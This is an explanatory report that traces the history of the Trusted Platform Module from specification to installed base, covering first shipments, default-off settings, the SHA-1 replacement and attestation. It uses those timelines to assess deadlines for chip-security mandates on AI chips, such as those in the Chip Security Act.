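# How long hardware security features take to go from specification to installed base, and what that implies for AI chip governance

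## The stages between a specification and an installed base

Hardware security features are functions in a computer's chips, circuit boards or start-up software that protect secret keys, check which programs a machine runs, or prove the machine's condition to someone elsewhere. The best known is probably the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standardized component that stores keys and records what software a computer started. Engineers usually write a specification for how such a feature must behave, so that products from different companies work together. It then takes years before most machines in use have the feature, and sometimes many more before anyone relies on it.

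US lawmakers now want AI chips to carry similar features, such as one that reveals whether a chip has been smuggled into a forbidden country. A rule that relies on a chip feature works only once enough chips have the feature and their owners have switched it on. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years of technical work to make such features secure enough. It urges policymakers to begin at once and notes that governments could leave the features unused until they need them. The estimate covers the engineering work but not the time owners take to replace their existing chips.

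The same problem shapes the Chip Security Act, a bill against the smuggling of AI chips that cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee on March 26, 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The text offered in June (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026) would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips, using only techniques feasible on the day of enactment. Better mechanisms would wait for an assessment due within two years, and the department could then take two more years to require them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, puts the total at about four years in the worst case and notes that the original bill of May 2025 allowed 180 days for the first requirement. The worst case may be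 longer than four years, because Huizenga's text orders a new assessment every year for three years after the first, and a mechanism that Commerce identified only in the last of them could arrive seven years after enactment.

The act does not direct Commerce to require a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. If existing chips can perform the check, the first deadline does not have to allow for the slowest part of the process. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", while Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. In November the act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration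 for the Senate's annual defense bill. On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a set of chip-export measures for that package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico.

### How a machine proves what it is running

Firmware is low-level software stored on a device that starts and controls the device's hardware. It runs before the operating system does, and the manufacturer can often update it after sale. Ordinary software cannot reliably check its own integrity. Osborn and Challener (2013) explain in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* that malware running with the same privileges as an antivirus program can disable it. The checks therefore have to begin in a component that malware cannot reach, which engineers call the root of trust. Everyone assumes that this component behaves correctly, and all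 other checks on the machine depend on it.

A device measures a piece of software by hashing it before running it. A hash is a short number that a fixed formula computes from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different number. Signing keys come in pairs. The device signs statements with the private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone who has the public key can check the signatures. Attestation combines measurement and signing. The device signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs, which another party can check.

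Suppose a hospital will send patient records to a distant server only if the server is running approved software. When the server powers on, a small piece of write-protected code runs first. It hashes the firmware (F) and passes the result to the TPM. The firmware then hashes the bootloader (L), the program that loads the operating system, and the bootloader hashes the core of the operating system (K). Each hash goes to the TPM before the next program starts. The TPM keeps a running record in a register that software cannot set directly. Software can only extend it, which means that the TPM joins the old value to the new measurement and hashes the pair:

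R1 = H(R0 ∥ H(F))

R2 = H(R1 ∥ H(L))

R3 = H(R2 ∥ H(K))

Here H is the hash function, R0 is the register's starting value and ∥ means "joined to". If an intruder has altered the bootloader, R2 and R3 will both be wrong. Nothing that runs later can repair the record, because no known sequence of further extensions restores the right value.

The hospital now sends the server a random number, n. The TPM hashes R3 together with n and signs the result with a key it reserves for this purpose. The random number stops the server from replaying an answer it gave last month, when its software was still clean. The hospital's checking program verifies the signature, compares the result with the one that approved software would produce, and releases or withholds the records. In the RFC Editor's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document for internet engineers, the server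 is called the attester and its signed answer is called evidence. The checking program is the verifier, and the hospital, which acts on the program's result, is the relying party.

Many organizations had to act before that exchange could happen. One fitted the TPM and protected the first code the server runs against rewriting, another wrote firmware that takes measurements, and the server's owner switched the TPM on. The hospital also needed a list of acceptable measurements, which changes whenever the manufacturer updates the firmware.

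### Nine stages and who controls them

| Stage | Who controls it | What can overlap with it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | A standards committee, or a single company | Prototypes, at the risk of rework |
| Published specification | The same body | Early chip design |
| Chip design and manufacture | The chip designer and the factory | Firmware and operating-system work |
| Integration into boards and firmware | Makers of computers, boards and firmware | Operating-system testing, on sample chips |
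| Operating-system support | Operating-system developers | Chip design, with the help of emulators |
| Default-on shipment | Computer makers, sometimes under pressure from large buyers | Replacement of older machines |
| Activation | The machine's owner, unless the factory has done it | Replacement of older machines |
| Replacement of older machines | Owners and their budgets | Every stage after first shipment |
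| Reliance by an outside checker | The checker: a customer, an employer, a regulator | Checking software can be ready early |

Adding up the stages would overstate the total time, since several of them run side by side. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide to chip design from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how software teams load the unfinished design onto large banks of reprogrammable chips, which imitate it at reduced speed. Engineers can start Linux on this imitation and test firmware months before the real chip exists. Later, the designer sends partners boards with sample chips so that software support is ready on the day of sale.

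How far the work can overlap depends partly on the specification. Osborn and Challener recount that the committee behind TPM 1.2 described the component's behavior in pseudocode, an informal description that can't be run as a program. Manufacturers interpreted it differently and implemented the same commands in slightly different ways. Some fixed their TPMs with firmware updates, but others had permanently burned the code in at the factory. For version 2.0, the committee wrote the specification in the programming language C, so the document comes with a working software model of the component.

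Other stages depend on earlier ones. A computer maker cannot ship a feature switched on if it makes the operating system fail. An outside checker can write its software early, but it cannot refuse every machine that lacks the feature while most of its customers own such machines. Replacement is slow for a different reason, because it depends on how fast new machines arrive and old ones retire, which engineers cannot speed up. Most early TPMs were never switched on because PC makers shipped them off, even though activation seems trivial compared with the other stages.

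### How long a new chip takes

Wong and colleagues divide chipmaking into thirteen steps, from planning to volume production. Designers first settle what the chip must do and how much area each part may occupy. They then write its behavior as code at the register-transfer level (RTL). Testing that code can take up to 70 percent of a project's total effort. Next, software turns the code into a physical layout of transistors and wires. The finished layout then goes to the factory, a milestone called tape-out.

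Estimates of the time before tape-out vary with the kind of chip. *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Tom's Hardware) gives 18 months to two years as typical for a custom chip designed from scratch. *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* (HotHardware) gives two to three years from concept to tape-out for a high-performance chip on the newest manufacturing process. Both figures come from trade reporters rather than project records, so they are rough guides.

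Wong and colleagues put the time from tape-out to the first finished chips at 8 to 12 weeks, though elsewhere in the same guide they allow three to four months for making the wafers. Customers can pay for priority and save several weeks. The first version of a chip rarely goes into production, because engineers find faults in it and revise the design. Each revision can require a new set of masks, the stencils used to print the circuit, which costs tens of millions of dollars and adds months of delay. The chip then needs reliability tests, boards and drivers. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports that Nvidia's newest AI chip, Rubin, taped out in October 2025 and that systems using it were on their way to customers in August 2026. That is about ten months, for a company with long experience. Adding that to the reporters' figures for the time before tape-out gives between two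 and a third and just under four years from concept to first shipment.

A new manufacturing process has its own timeline. In March 2023, Intel gave lead customers an early design kit for its 18A process, with the level of detail at which real chip design usually begins. Intel launched its own first 18A processors in January 2026, 34 months later.

The RTL freeze is the most important date in this schedule for a security feature. After it, the design team accepts only bug fixes, and each fix has to pass a formal review. A new feature would reopen testing that the team has just finished. A company could in principle add one in a major revision after the first chips come back from fabrication. But that means repeating design, testing and layout, and Wong and colleagues estimate that even a three-month delay costs billions of dollars in the AI market, so a feature that misses the freeze waits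 for the next generation.

Just missing a freeze can delay a feature by almost the whole interval between freezes. Suppose a hypothetical company freezes a new design every 24 months and sells the first chips 18 months after each freeze. A feature that is finished and tested one month before a freeze reaches customers in 19 months. A feature that is ready one month after a freeze waits 23 months for the next one and another 18 for the chips, 41 in all. If features are equally likely to be ready at any time, the average wait is 30 months. Freezing a design every year would reduce the average to 24 months and the wait after missing a freeze by a month to 29, but no wait could be shorter than the 18 months between freeze and sale.

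The practical cut-off for a new feature falls before the freeze, because project managers choose during planning which blocks will be ready in time. Wong and colleagues report that only 20 to 30 percent of the code in most modern chips is custom, and that the rest comes from earlier designs or outside suppliers. A team may therefore be able to meet the cut-off by licensing a security block that another company has already built and tested. Firmware can add a feature even after the freeze, as long as the chip already contains the circuits that the feature needs.

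### One feature, several lead times

AI has begun to shorten the design stage. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it and the chip company Broadcom had taken Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models, from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with OpenAI's own models speeding up parts of the work. The announcement's summary gives a different endpoint, describing the nine months as "from design to production". Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the middle of 2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, to the tape-out in November 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI had only engineering samples. It planned a first deployment by the end of the year, but Shan and colleagues expect most of the output in late 2027, more than three years after hiring began. These figures differ mainly because they use different start and end points.

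The spread is wider for a standard because more stages lie between the specification and the installed base. The industry alliance behind the TPM published its first specification in 2001. Osborn and Challener wrote that by 2013 PCs had been shipping with TPMs for more than a decade, so the first products followed within about two years. Microsoft made a TPM a condition for installing Windows 11 in 2021, twenty years after the specification. The TPM therefore took about two years or twenty, depending on whether the count ends at the first products or at the Windows 11 requirement. The result also depends on the version. The committee began work on the next version in 2005 and had a draft of TPM 2.0 out for public comment in 2013. Microsoft announced that computers submitted for Windows certification after January 1, 2015 would need TPM 2.0. That deadline fell ten years after committee work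 began and about two years after the draft.

Comparison between features therefore needs fixed dates. Five are enough:

- Specification date: the day a standards body or company published a version complete enough to build from. Drafts and announcements get dates of their own.
- First shipment: the day a customer could first buy a product containing the feature.
- Default-on shipment: the point from which most new products of the relevant kind left the factory with the feature enabled.
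- Half of the installed base: the point at which half of all the relevant machines or chips in use, old and new together, contain the feature, whether or not it is on.
- Active use: the point from which owners have the feature switched on and a named person, company or program routinely depends on it.

A lead time runs from the specification date to one of the other four dates, so the figure means little unless the end date is named. The last two dates also need a stated population, since half of one company's servers is a much easier target than half of the world's. Because those dates depend on the population chosen, the dates need not fall in the order listed. For example, Google already checks remotely that the chips in its own data centers are free of tampering, as CNAS notes, and it could start doing so before anyone else's machines supported such checks.

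## The Trusted Platform Module, from the 1999 alliance to version 2.0

Five computer companies began work on the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) in 1999, and its standards body announced a major revision in March 2026. On most PCs of the 2000s, the TPM was a small chip on the main circuit board. It is passive, meaning it responds to commands from the machine's software and never acts on its own. Its platform configuration registers (PCRs) hold a running record of what the machine has started.

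### Locking a key to a machine's state

Software can only extend these registers, and real hashes are too long to follow by eye. Imagine instead a register with two digits, and a toy "hash" that keeps the last two digits of 7 × old value + measurement. A laptop with an encrypted disk then starts like this:

1. The register begins at 00. Write-protected code measures the firmware as 23. Since 7 × 0 + 23 = 23, the register now holds 23.
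2. The firmware measures the bootloader as 58. Since 7 × 23 + 58 = 219, the register now holds 19.
3. The bootloader asks the TPM for the key to the disk. The owner's encryption program earlier sealed that key to the value 19, so the TPM will release it only while the register holds 19. It does, and the laptop starts.

Suppose a thief installs an altered bootloader whose measurement is 59. The register ends at 20, so the TPM withholds the key. With the toy formula, the thief could bring the register back to 19 by extending it once more with 79, but nobody knows how to find such a value for a real hash function. A legitimate firmware update also changes the register, so the owner will need a recovery key unless their software prepares for the update.

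In the earlier example, the server gave the hospital a signed answer, which engineers call a quote. A quote reports the contents of the same kind of register to an outside checker. Sealing needs no outside checker, so a single buyer can benefit from it at once. Microsoft uses sealing in its BitLocker disk encryption and says it invented the registers, sealing and attestation for the original TPM.

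The designers wanted the module to add no more than $1 to the cost of a PC, according to Osborn and Challener. The first chips cost far more. An IBM manager recalls in TechNewsWorld's *Computers with Security Chips Poised for Takeoff* that IBM at first charged $50 for its security chip, which cost the company about half that. Atmel (2002), the chipmaker that supplied IBM, listed its first standard TPM at $5 in volume. By early 2005 IBM's cost was near a dollar and it charged customers nothing for the chip. Dell announced its first notebooks with TPMs around the same time. An analyst at the market-research firm IDC blamed the slow start on the chip's cost and on primitive software that gave buyers few uses for it.

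### Which chip was the first TPM

Documents from the time point to May 2002 as the date of the first TPM. A 2005 eWEEK article dated it to 1999, and other accounts give 2003.

IBM sold a security chip before any TPM standard existed. The Register's *IBM to built crypto-on-a-chip into all its PCs* (1999) announced the chip's launch that September, and Redmond Magazine's *Big Blue Ships Windows 2000 Systems* (2000) reported that several IBM desktops included such a chip as standard by the following January. IBM, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, Intel and Microsoft had formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) in January 1999, but it had only a draft specification by October. Network World's *Trusted PCs* (2003) describes IBM's design as the model for the alliance's specification, which makes the 1999 chip a predecessor of the TPM.

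*Study on the Impact of Trusted Computing on Identity and Identity Management*, by the European research network FIDIS, gives the dates of the alliance's specifications. The alliance released a public draft in August 2000 and version 1.0 in February 2001, although Redmond Channel Partner's *IBM Industry Group Unveil Secure Platform* (2001) already described version 1.0 on January 30. Version 1.1, released in August 2001, corrected errors and addressed practical implementation problems. A companion document for PCs followed in September, and version 1.1b in May 2002.

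IBM (2002) announced the ThinkPad T30 on April 24, 2002, and began selling it on May 8. Select models carried what IBM called the first security product to conform to version 1.1. In July, Atmel described its chip in the T30 as the first TCPA module to ship in a production PC. Atmel's data sheet lists the chip as a version 1.1b part, so 1.1b hardware probably also reached customers in 2002. Histories may give 2003 because a new nonprofit, the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), replaced the alliance in April 2003 and adopted its specifications.

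The first TPM arrived nine months after version 1.1, or fifteen after version 1.0. Gonsalves (2002), in *Trusted Computing Gear to Make Spring Splash*, reported in February that IBM already expected to ship in April. Chipmakers rarely develop a new chip that fast, but IBM and Atmel were building on earlier work. IBM had assigned engineers to the problem in 1998 and had sold the earlier chip for more than two years. Counting from 1998, the first standard product took about four years.

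Version 1.2 took longer to reach buyers. The TCG released it on November 5, 2003, and expected the first modules in the first half of 2004 (Hachman, 2003, *Trusted Computing Encryption Chip Updated*). Atmel introduced a 1.2 chip in February 2004 and was sending development boards to key partners. A Trusted Computing Group (2004) briefing that June still listed version 1.1b modules from three manufacturers. Infineon announced on May 31, 2005, that its 1.2 module was available (*Infineon Announces Trusted Platform Module to Enhance PC Security*, 2005), and eWEEK found 1.2 modules in Gateway and HP computers that year. The wait was at most about 19 months.

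Coordination was part of the difficulty in these early years. Monty Wiseman, one of the designers, recalls in the Trusted Computing Group's *Reflecting on the TPM* (2025) that five or six vendors had each built a different interface between the module and the rest of the PC. Wiseman's biggest challenge was persuading these competitors to agree on one. Formal international standardization did not delay the module. Manufacturers had been selling version 1.2 for about four years by May 2009, when, as the Trusted Computing Group recounts, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published it.

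### Chips sold and machines in use

There is no public count of TPMs in working machines. Most early figures come from IDC or from companies that sold the chips. Enterprise Systems Journal's *Q&A* (2005) and Route Fifty (2013), a news site for state and local government, each give a total without naming a source. Other totals come from the Trusted Computing Group, in a timeline of its history and in *How the TPM will protect computing devices over the next 25 years*. The newest forecast is in ABI Research's *Stagnant Demand for Trusted Platform Modules in the PC Client Market* (2024).

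| Date | Figure | Who gave it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2003 | Over 4 million | Network World | IBM machines sold since 1999 |
| February 2004 | Over 5 million | Atmel | Atmel's chips sold since 1998 |
| 2004 | 8 million | IDC, in TechNewsWorld | Computers sold that year |
| 2005 | 20 million | IDC forecast, in TechNewsWorld | Computers sold that year |
| September 2005 | Over 15 million | Enterprise Systems Journal | PCs with a module, probably all sold to date |
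| 2010 | Nearly 1 billion | Trusted Computing Group | TPMs in systems of all kinds |
| February 2013 | About 600 million | Route Fifty | Chips shipped to date, including some in phones and cars |
| About 2025 | Over 2 billion | Trusted Computing Group | Devices with a TPM, with no stated allowance for scrapped ones |
| 2028 | 199 million | ABI Research forecast | Shipments in that year |

The two earliest rows mix standard TPMs with IBM's older chip. Atmel labeled all 5 million chips as compliant with version 1.1, which can't be right because sales began in 1998, before the alliance formed in 1999.

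The totals for 2010 and 2013 contradict each other, since cumulative shipments cannot fall. The lower total is more plausible. IDC forecast in 2005 that annual shipments would grow from 20 million that year to 250 million in 2010. At a steady growth rate, shipments over those six years would total about 600 million, well short of a billion. Even IDC's forecast for 2010 looks high compared with ABI's figure of 199 million for 2028, although ABI may not count TPMs that run as firmware inside a processor.

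Redmond Channel Partner's *IDC PC Sales Growth To Remain Robust in 2006* (2005) gives IDC's total of 179 million PCs for 2004 and its forecast of 207 million for 2005. On those totals, TPMs were in about 4 percent of new computers in 2004 and, if the forecast held, about 10 percent in 2005.

Business PCs accounted for nearly all of these. HP followed IBM, first with a desktop and then, in October 2003, with a notebook. Dell and Gateway joined in 2005. According to the TCG's timeline, virtually every enterprise system from the top 20 vendors had a module in 2006, but the timeline also gives predicted shipments of only about 20 million for that year, less than a tenth of the PC market. Either the prediction was too low or "enterprise system" meant a fairly narrow range of models.

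Consumer PCs had no TPMs in mid-2005, according to eWEEK. A Lenovo manager thought they might arrive by the end of that year, but a Gateway executive was less hopeful because the software was "cryptic at best". In 2013, Osborn and Challener still described the TPM as part of most enterprise-class machines. Consumer models caught up largely because of Microsoft's later requirements for Windows.

TPMs began shipping in servers at about the same time as the server specification came out. When the TCG published it in mid-2005, IBM was already shipping TPMs in two server models. The TCG's timeline dates the first servers with TPMs to 2006, but eWEEK reported IBM's shipments at the time and quoted the company.

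By a rough calculation, the share of all PCs in use that had a TPM probably did not reach half until after February 2013. IDC's growth forecast implied sales of nearly 300 million PCs in 2009. If sales ran at that level and PCs lasted five years, about 1.5 billion were in use in early 2013. The 600 million TPMs shipped by then would cover at most 40 percent of them, since some were in other devices and some had been scrapped. Business PCs reached half sooner, by about 2008 if nearly all new ones had a TPM from 2006.

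### Nine years to replace a hash function

By then the design had a serious weakness in SHA-1, the single hash function on which every TPM up to version 1.2 relied. In 2005 cryptographers published an attack that made it easier to find collisions, which are pairs of different files with the same hash. SHA-1's designers intended finding a collision to take about 2<sup>80</sup> attempts. The 2005 attack cut this to 2<sup>69</sup>, and by 2013 Osborn and Challener put the estimate at 2<sup>61.5</sup>, about 370,000 times fewer than intended.

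This did not let intruders forge boot records, because forging one requires a malicious file with the same hash as a particular approved file, which is much harder to find than any two files with the same hash. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began phasing out SHA-1 that year, and the TPM committee started work on a new version of the TPM.

The committee could not simply replace SHA-1 with the stronger SHA-256 because the early TPM design had no room for a longer hash. When the committee designed the early versions, US rules imposed record-keeping duties on exporters of chips with symmetric encryption, in which the same key locks and unlocks data. Computer makers would have found these duties prohibitively difficult to meet, so the designers used only RSA, a public-key method suited to very short messages. They had to fit everything the TPM encrypted about a key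 into one RSA operation. David Challener recalls in *Reflecting on the TPM* that two of the designers spent an evening at a blackboard counting bits until everything fitted, with about three to spare. A SHA-256 hash is 96 bits longer than a SHA-1 hash, and shortening it to fit would have weakened it.

To remove the size limit, the committee rebuilt the key structure. Version 2.0 encrypts stored keys symmetrically and protects the symmetric key with a parent key. It also identifies each algorithm by a number in a separate table, so the committee can add an algorithm without rewriting the specification.

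The redesign expanded to address other complaints. It replaced the ambiguous pseudocode with code that compiles, allowed more flexible rules for who may use a key, and reversed the earlier decision to ship TPMs switched off. Route Fifty reports that the first versions did not meet federal standards for government cryptography, and that the National Security Agency helped develop the new version.

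Chinese rules had meanwhile split the market. Osborn and Challener explain that the rules required domestic algorithms in commercial products, so Dell and Lenovo fitted a separate Chinese module to machines sold there. China had to publish its algorithms before they could be included in version 2.0. The first public draft contained them, but in 2013 the committee was still arguing over whether to keep them. Russia banned TPMs altogether, and its published standards omitted parameters that the committee would have needed to add Russian algorithms.

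Trusted Computing Group (2014) announced version 2.0 on April 9, 2014, about nine years after work began. Manufacturers kept building the old design throughout that time. By IDC's figures, only about 30 million TPMs had shipped by the end of 2005. If the total of 600 million for early 2013 is right, more than nine in ten of those chips shipped after the attack on SHA-1 with SHA-1 still fixed inside them.

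The wait for an installed base began in 2001 for buyers who would accept any TPM, but it began again in 2014 for those who needed a stronger hash, because most of the chips already in the field could not provide one. On the generous assumptions that every new PC had version 2.0 within a year of its publication and that PCs last five years, half of the PCs in use would have had the stronger hash by late 2017, more than 12 years after the committee started work. The specification would have taken about three quarters of that time, so faster chip production would have made little difference.

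The next change of algorithms is already under way. Large quantum computers could break RSA, and in March 2026 the TCG added two methods meant to withstand them (Trusted Computing Group, *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks*, 2026). This time it could extend version 2.0 instead of replacing it. By August, *wolfTPM Adds Post Quantum Support for the SealSQ QVault TPM* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) had announced software support for one of the first modules with such methods in hardware. The TCG distinguishes TPMs that are ready for the new methods from those that an upgrade could make ready, and owners of older chips in neither group will have to wait for new hardware.

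### Dates for the two generations

Version 1.1 is the better starting point for the first generation, because it fixed the implementation problems in version 1.0 and the first product followed it.

| Milestone | Versions 1.1 to 1.2 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification date | August 2001 | April 2014 |
| First shipment | May 2002, after 9 months | No firm date; the TCG launched certification for PC modules in 2015 |
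| Default-on shipment | Never, because PC makers shipped the TPM switched off | Depended on Microsoft's requirements for new Windows PCs |
| Half of the installed base | Business PCs: about 2008, after 7 years. All PCs, counting any version: probably after February 2013, more than 11 years | No count; late 2017 for all PCs on the generous assumptions above |
| Active use | Limited: in April 2014 few enterprises had made TPMs part of their security plans, according to Ashford (2014), in *TCG Releases TPM 2.0 Specification for Improved Security* | No firm date; Windows features such as BitLocker now use it |

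## Why most early TPMs were never switched on

On a typical business PC of the 2000s, the owner had to arrange up to five things before the TPM did anything useful:

1. Switch it on. The owner restarted the PC, opened the firmware settings, found the right menu and enabled the module.
2. Take ownership. The first person to set an owner password became the module's owner. Until then, a TPM 1.2 could not create or load keys, so it could neither seal a disk key nor sign a quote.
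3. Obtain a certificate for the endorsement key, a key pair unique to each TPM. In the certificate, usually the manufacturer vouches that the public key belongs to a genuine module.
4. Install a software stack, the library through which programs send commands to the module. Microsoft (2003) acknowledged that Windows did not natively support TPM 1.1, so PC makers supplied their own software. Pirker and Haas, in *A Brief Reflection on Trusted Platform Module Support*, recall that developers could not simply recompile a program written for one vendor's stack to run on another's.
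5. Find a use for it, such as a disk-encryption program or an outside checker that wanted its quotes.

*Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (Safford, 2002) explains that an owner needs the certificate only to prove to a third party that a PC contains an approved module. Safford, who worked at IBM Research, adds that IBM had never recorded its chips' endorsement keys because no customer had asked. Other suppliers may have done more, since Network Computing's *Trusted Computing* describes modules that arrived with both key and certificate installed.

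Osborn and Challener said the biggest hindrance to TPM 1.2 was that the module shipped switched off, because most people never open their firmware settings. Challener had worked on the first TPM and co-chaired the committee that designed its successor, so this is an insider's judgment rather than a measurement. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reached a similar view in a white paper on the Trusted Computing Group's site. Several major vendors shipped TPMs switched off, and the initial state varied even within one vendor's product lines. Software developers could not rely on finding a working TPM, so they wrote few programs for it, which left owners with little reason to switch it on.

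### The argument over who controls a PC

Vendors shipped the TPM switched off because of a public dispute. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, released the first version of *TCPA / Palladium Frequently Asked Questions* (2002) seven weeks after IBM began selling the first PC with a standard TPM. Palladium was Microsoft's plan for a protected environment inside Windows, which the company later renamed the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB).

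Microsoft planned to run a small second system, the nexus, alongside Windows. Programs written for the nexus could hide their memory from all other software, including Windows. They could also seal data so that no other program could open it, and prove to a remote server what software was running. Microsoft expected TPM 1.2 to hold the keys.

In *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, Anderson (2003) objected that such a system would transfer control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software. It could be used for digital rights management (DRM), which limits what buyers can do with music and films. For example, a record company might sell a CD that played only three times. Anderson expected even larger effects on competition. A law firm with protected documents from a thousand clients would need each client's permission before switching to a rival word processor.

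Anderson also wrote that owners could always turn the technology off, but they would lose access to protected files and perhaps to their bank accounts. By 2008, Anderson warned, turning it off might be "simply intolerable".

Safford replied to the first version that a passive TPM cannot stop a program from running. Safford also said that the specification did not contain the lists of approved hardware and banned serial numbers that Anderson described, and that the chip was poorly suited to DRM because its designers had not protected it against physical attack by its owner. Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module FAQ* gave much the same answer in 2006 and added that no single authority issued certificates. Hachman reported that the group had also changed the design, adding a way in TPM version 1.2 for a PC to report its state without revealing personal information. Microsoft said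 that NGSCB was not DRM and that owners would decide which nexus programs ran, but agreed that other companies could build DRM on top of it.

These replies corrected real errors about the chip, but they did not answer Anderson's point about pressure. To turn a PC away, a film studio or bank needs only a passive module that accurately reports what the PC is running. An owner who needs that bank then has little choice but to comply. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2005) similarly criticized the Trusted Computing Group for putting "a lot of faith" in notices and opt-in.

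The Trusted Computing Group still made opt-in its policy. The earlier alliance had already promised that owners "must opt-in", according to a passage quoted in Joho the Blog's *AMI Replies on "Trusted Computing"*. In 2005 the group recommended that vendors ship TPMs in a state that required users to turn them on. Dave Grawrock, who led the writing of the original specification, recalls in the group's 2025 retrospective that the designers spent a lot of time countering "fearmongering".

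By then NGSCB was failing for a different reason. CRN's *Microsoft Shelves NGSCB Project As NX Moves To Center Stage* reported in 2004 that customers and software companies did not want to rewrite their programs for it. CRN's source, Microsoft product manager Mario Juarez, insisted at a conference that same week that the project was "alive and kicking" (eWeek's *Microsoft: Palladium Is Still Alive and Kicking*). In 2005 Microsoft confirmed to IT World Canada that it had postponed most of the plan. The group wrote opt-in into its guidance the same year Microsoft set aside the project behind much of the alarm, and PC makers kept shipping TPMs switched off for years afterward.

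### What version 2.0 changed

Under version 1.2, a PC's firmware also had little use for the TPM. Firmware runs before anyone can type an owner password, so its developers had to assume the TPM had no owner. The firmware could add measurements to the registers, but it could not create keys or securely check the result. The operating system or another program had to do that later.

In February 2011, the Trusted Computing Group partly fixed the problem by approving an interface that let vendors ship TPMs ready for use, so that no one had to enable them at the machine. TPM 2.0 then made "on" the default. It also gave the firmware its own rights, separate from the user's, so the firmware can create keys, encrypt data and check the registers whether or not the user ever uses the TPM.

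### Why disk encryption spread and attestation did not

Microsoft kept only one piece of NGSCB for its next version of Windows: Secure Startup, which became BitLocker. The Trusted Computing Group's *Replacing Vulnerable Software with Secure Hardware* estimates that manufacturers had shipped over 70 million PCs with TPMs before Microsoft used them.

BitLocker encrypts the disk with one key, encrypts that key with a second, and uses the TPM to seal the second. When a firmware update changes the measurements, Windows can reseal the second key without re-encrypting the disk.

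This use avoids most of the coordination problems that held the TPM back. BitLocker compares a PC with its own earlier state, so it needs no endorsement certificate or list of approved software from other companies. Microsoft wrote both BitLocker and the operating system, and in the same generation of Windows it added a shared service that let other programs use the TPM.

Remote attestation needs a certificate, a checker and a list of acceptable measurements. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* points out that standard formats for such lists exist, but most manufacturers do not publish the lists. Without them, a checker can tell that a server's register has changed but not whether a routine update or an attack changed it.

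The number of acceptable values also multiplies with each component. If ten components affect one register and each has five acceptable versions, the register has 5<sup>10</sup> acceptable values, or about 9.8 million. Checkers avoid needing a list of all these values by using the event log, which lists every measurement separately. They recompute the register from the log, confirm that the result matches the signed value, and then judge each entry individually. This requires only 50 approved hashes, though someone still has to supply them.

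Computer games have given some consumers a reason to switch the TPM on. Anderson suggested in 2003 that the technology could make cheating harder, and since 2021 Riot Games has required an enabled TPM 2.0 to play its shooter *Valorant* on Windows 11. Players can still leave the TPM off, but they then lose access to the game, which is a mild form of the pressure Anderson predicted.

### How many were in use

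Nobody has an exact count of the early TPMs in active use. The best-known estimate comes from Steven Sprague, then chief executive of Wave Systems, which sold TPM software and services. In Dark Reading's *Trusted Computing Group's hardware authentication technology pervasive, but rarely 'switched on'* (about 2011), he said no more than 1 to 2 percent of modules were in active use. He called this the industry consensus but cited no survey. *Technology now built into more than 500 million PCs* (Wilson, 2011) gives a total that would put active use at 5 to 10 million machines.

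Wilson was reporting from an NSA conference on trusted computing. A speaker there asked everyone who thought the technology was ready to deploy to stand up, and nobody did. Sprague named two large deployments, about 85,000 machines at PricewaterhouseCoopers and 80,000 at the chemical company BASF. Together they made up roughly one in 3,000 of the PCs with a TPM.

In a 2008 survey by the research firm Aberdeen Group, described by SC Media, four out of five organizations that used TPMs did so for logging in and protecting start-up, and two-thirds used them for full-disk encryption. The figures don't measure how many organizations left their TPMs idle.

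People in the industry offered several explanations besides the default setting. The Trusted Computing Group's *How to Use the TPM* lists cost and complexity among the reasons organizations gave most often. Sprague said that nine times out of ten the customer did not know the module was there. John Pescatore, an analyst at Gartner, thought the whole approach was out of date because employees increasingly chose their own devices.

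Later experience suggests that Osborn and Challener were only partly right about the default. TPM 2.0 came out in 2014 with the module on by default, yet Pirker and Haas found in 2024 that only a small number of applications used a TPM. The earlier default can explain why so many early modules went unused, but changing it only removed an obstacle and did not give software companies a reason to write for the TPM.

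Recent field studies have looked at how the modules behave rather than how many people use them:

- Svenda, Dufka and colleagues (2024), in *TPMScan*, collected data on 78 firmware versions from six manufacturers. Their sample included more than 200 computers, mostly from volunteers and a testing cluster, and 248 machines at a university. They found that manufacturers often generated endorsement keys outside the chip, which means that the private key existed elsewhere before the module received it.
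- Pirker and Haas queried nine platforms, two of them virtual machines, and found TPMs that followed three different revisions of the version 2.0 specification.
- 3mdeb's *Research of EK certificate chain sizes*, a small collection of field reports, found different certificate chains on two specimens of the same Infineon module. TPMs that ran as firmware in AMD processors had no endorsement certificates at all.

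The newest figure comes from a June 2026 survey by the game store Steam, in which more than 70 percent of users ran Windows 11, according to Windows Central's *Windows 11 hits a new PC gaming milestone on Steam* (2026). Windows 11 officially requires TPM 2.0, so most of those PCs probably have one, but the survey figure does not show how many owners use it for anything.

### Which shortfalls software can cure

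Sprague's estimate combines three different problems. A module may be off, on but missing the keys or certificate it needs, or working while nobody checks its output. A software update can fix some of these problems but not all.

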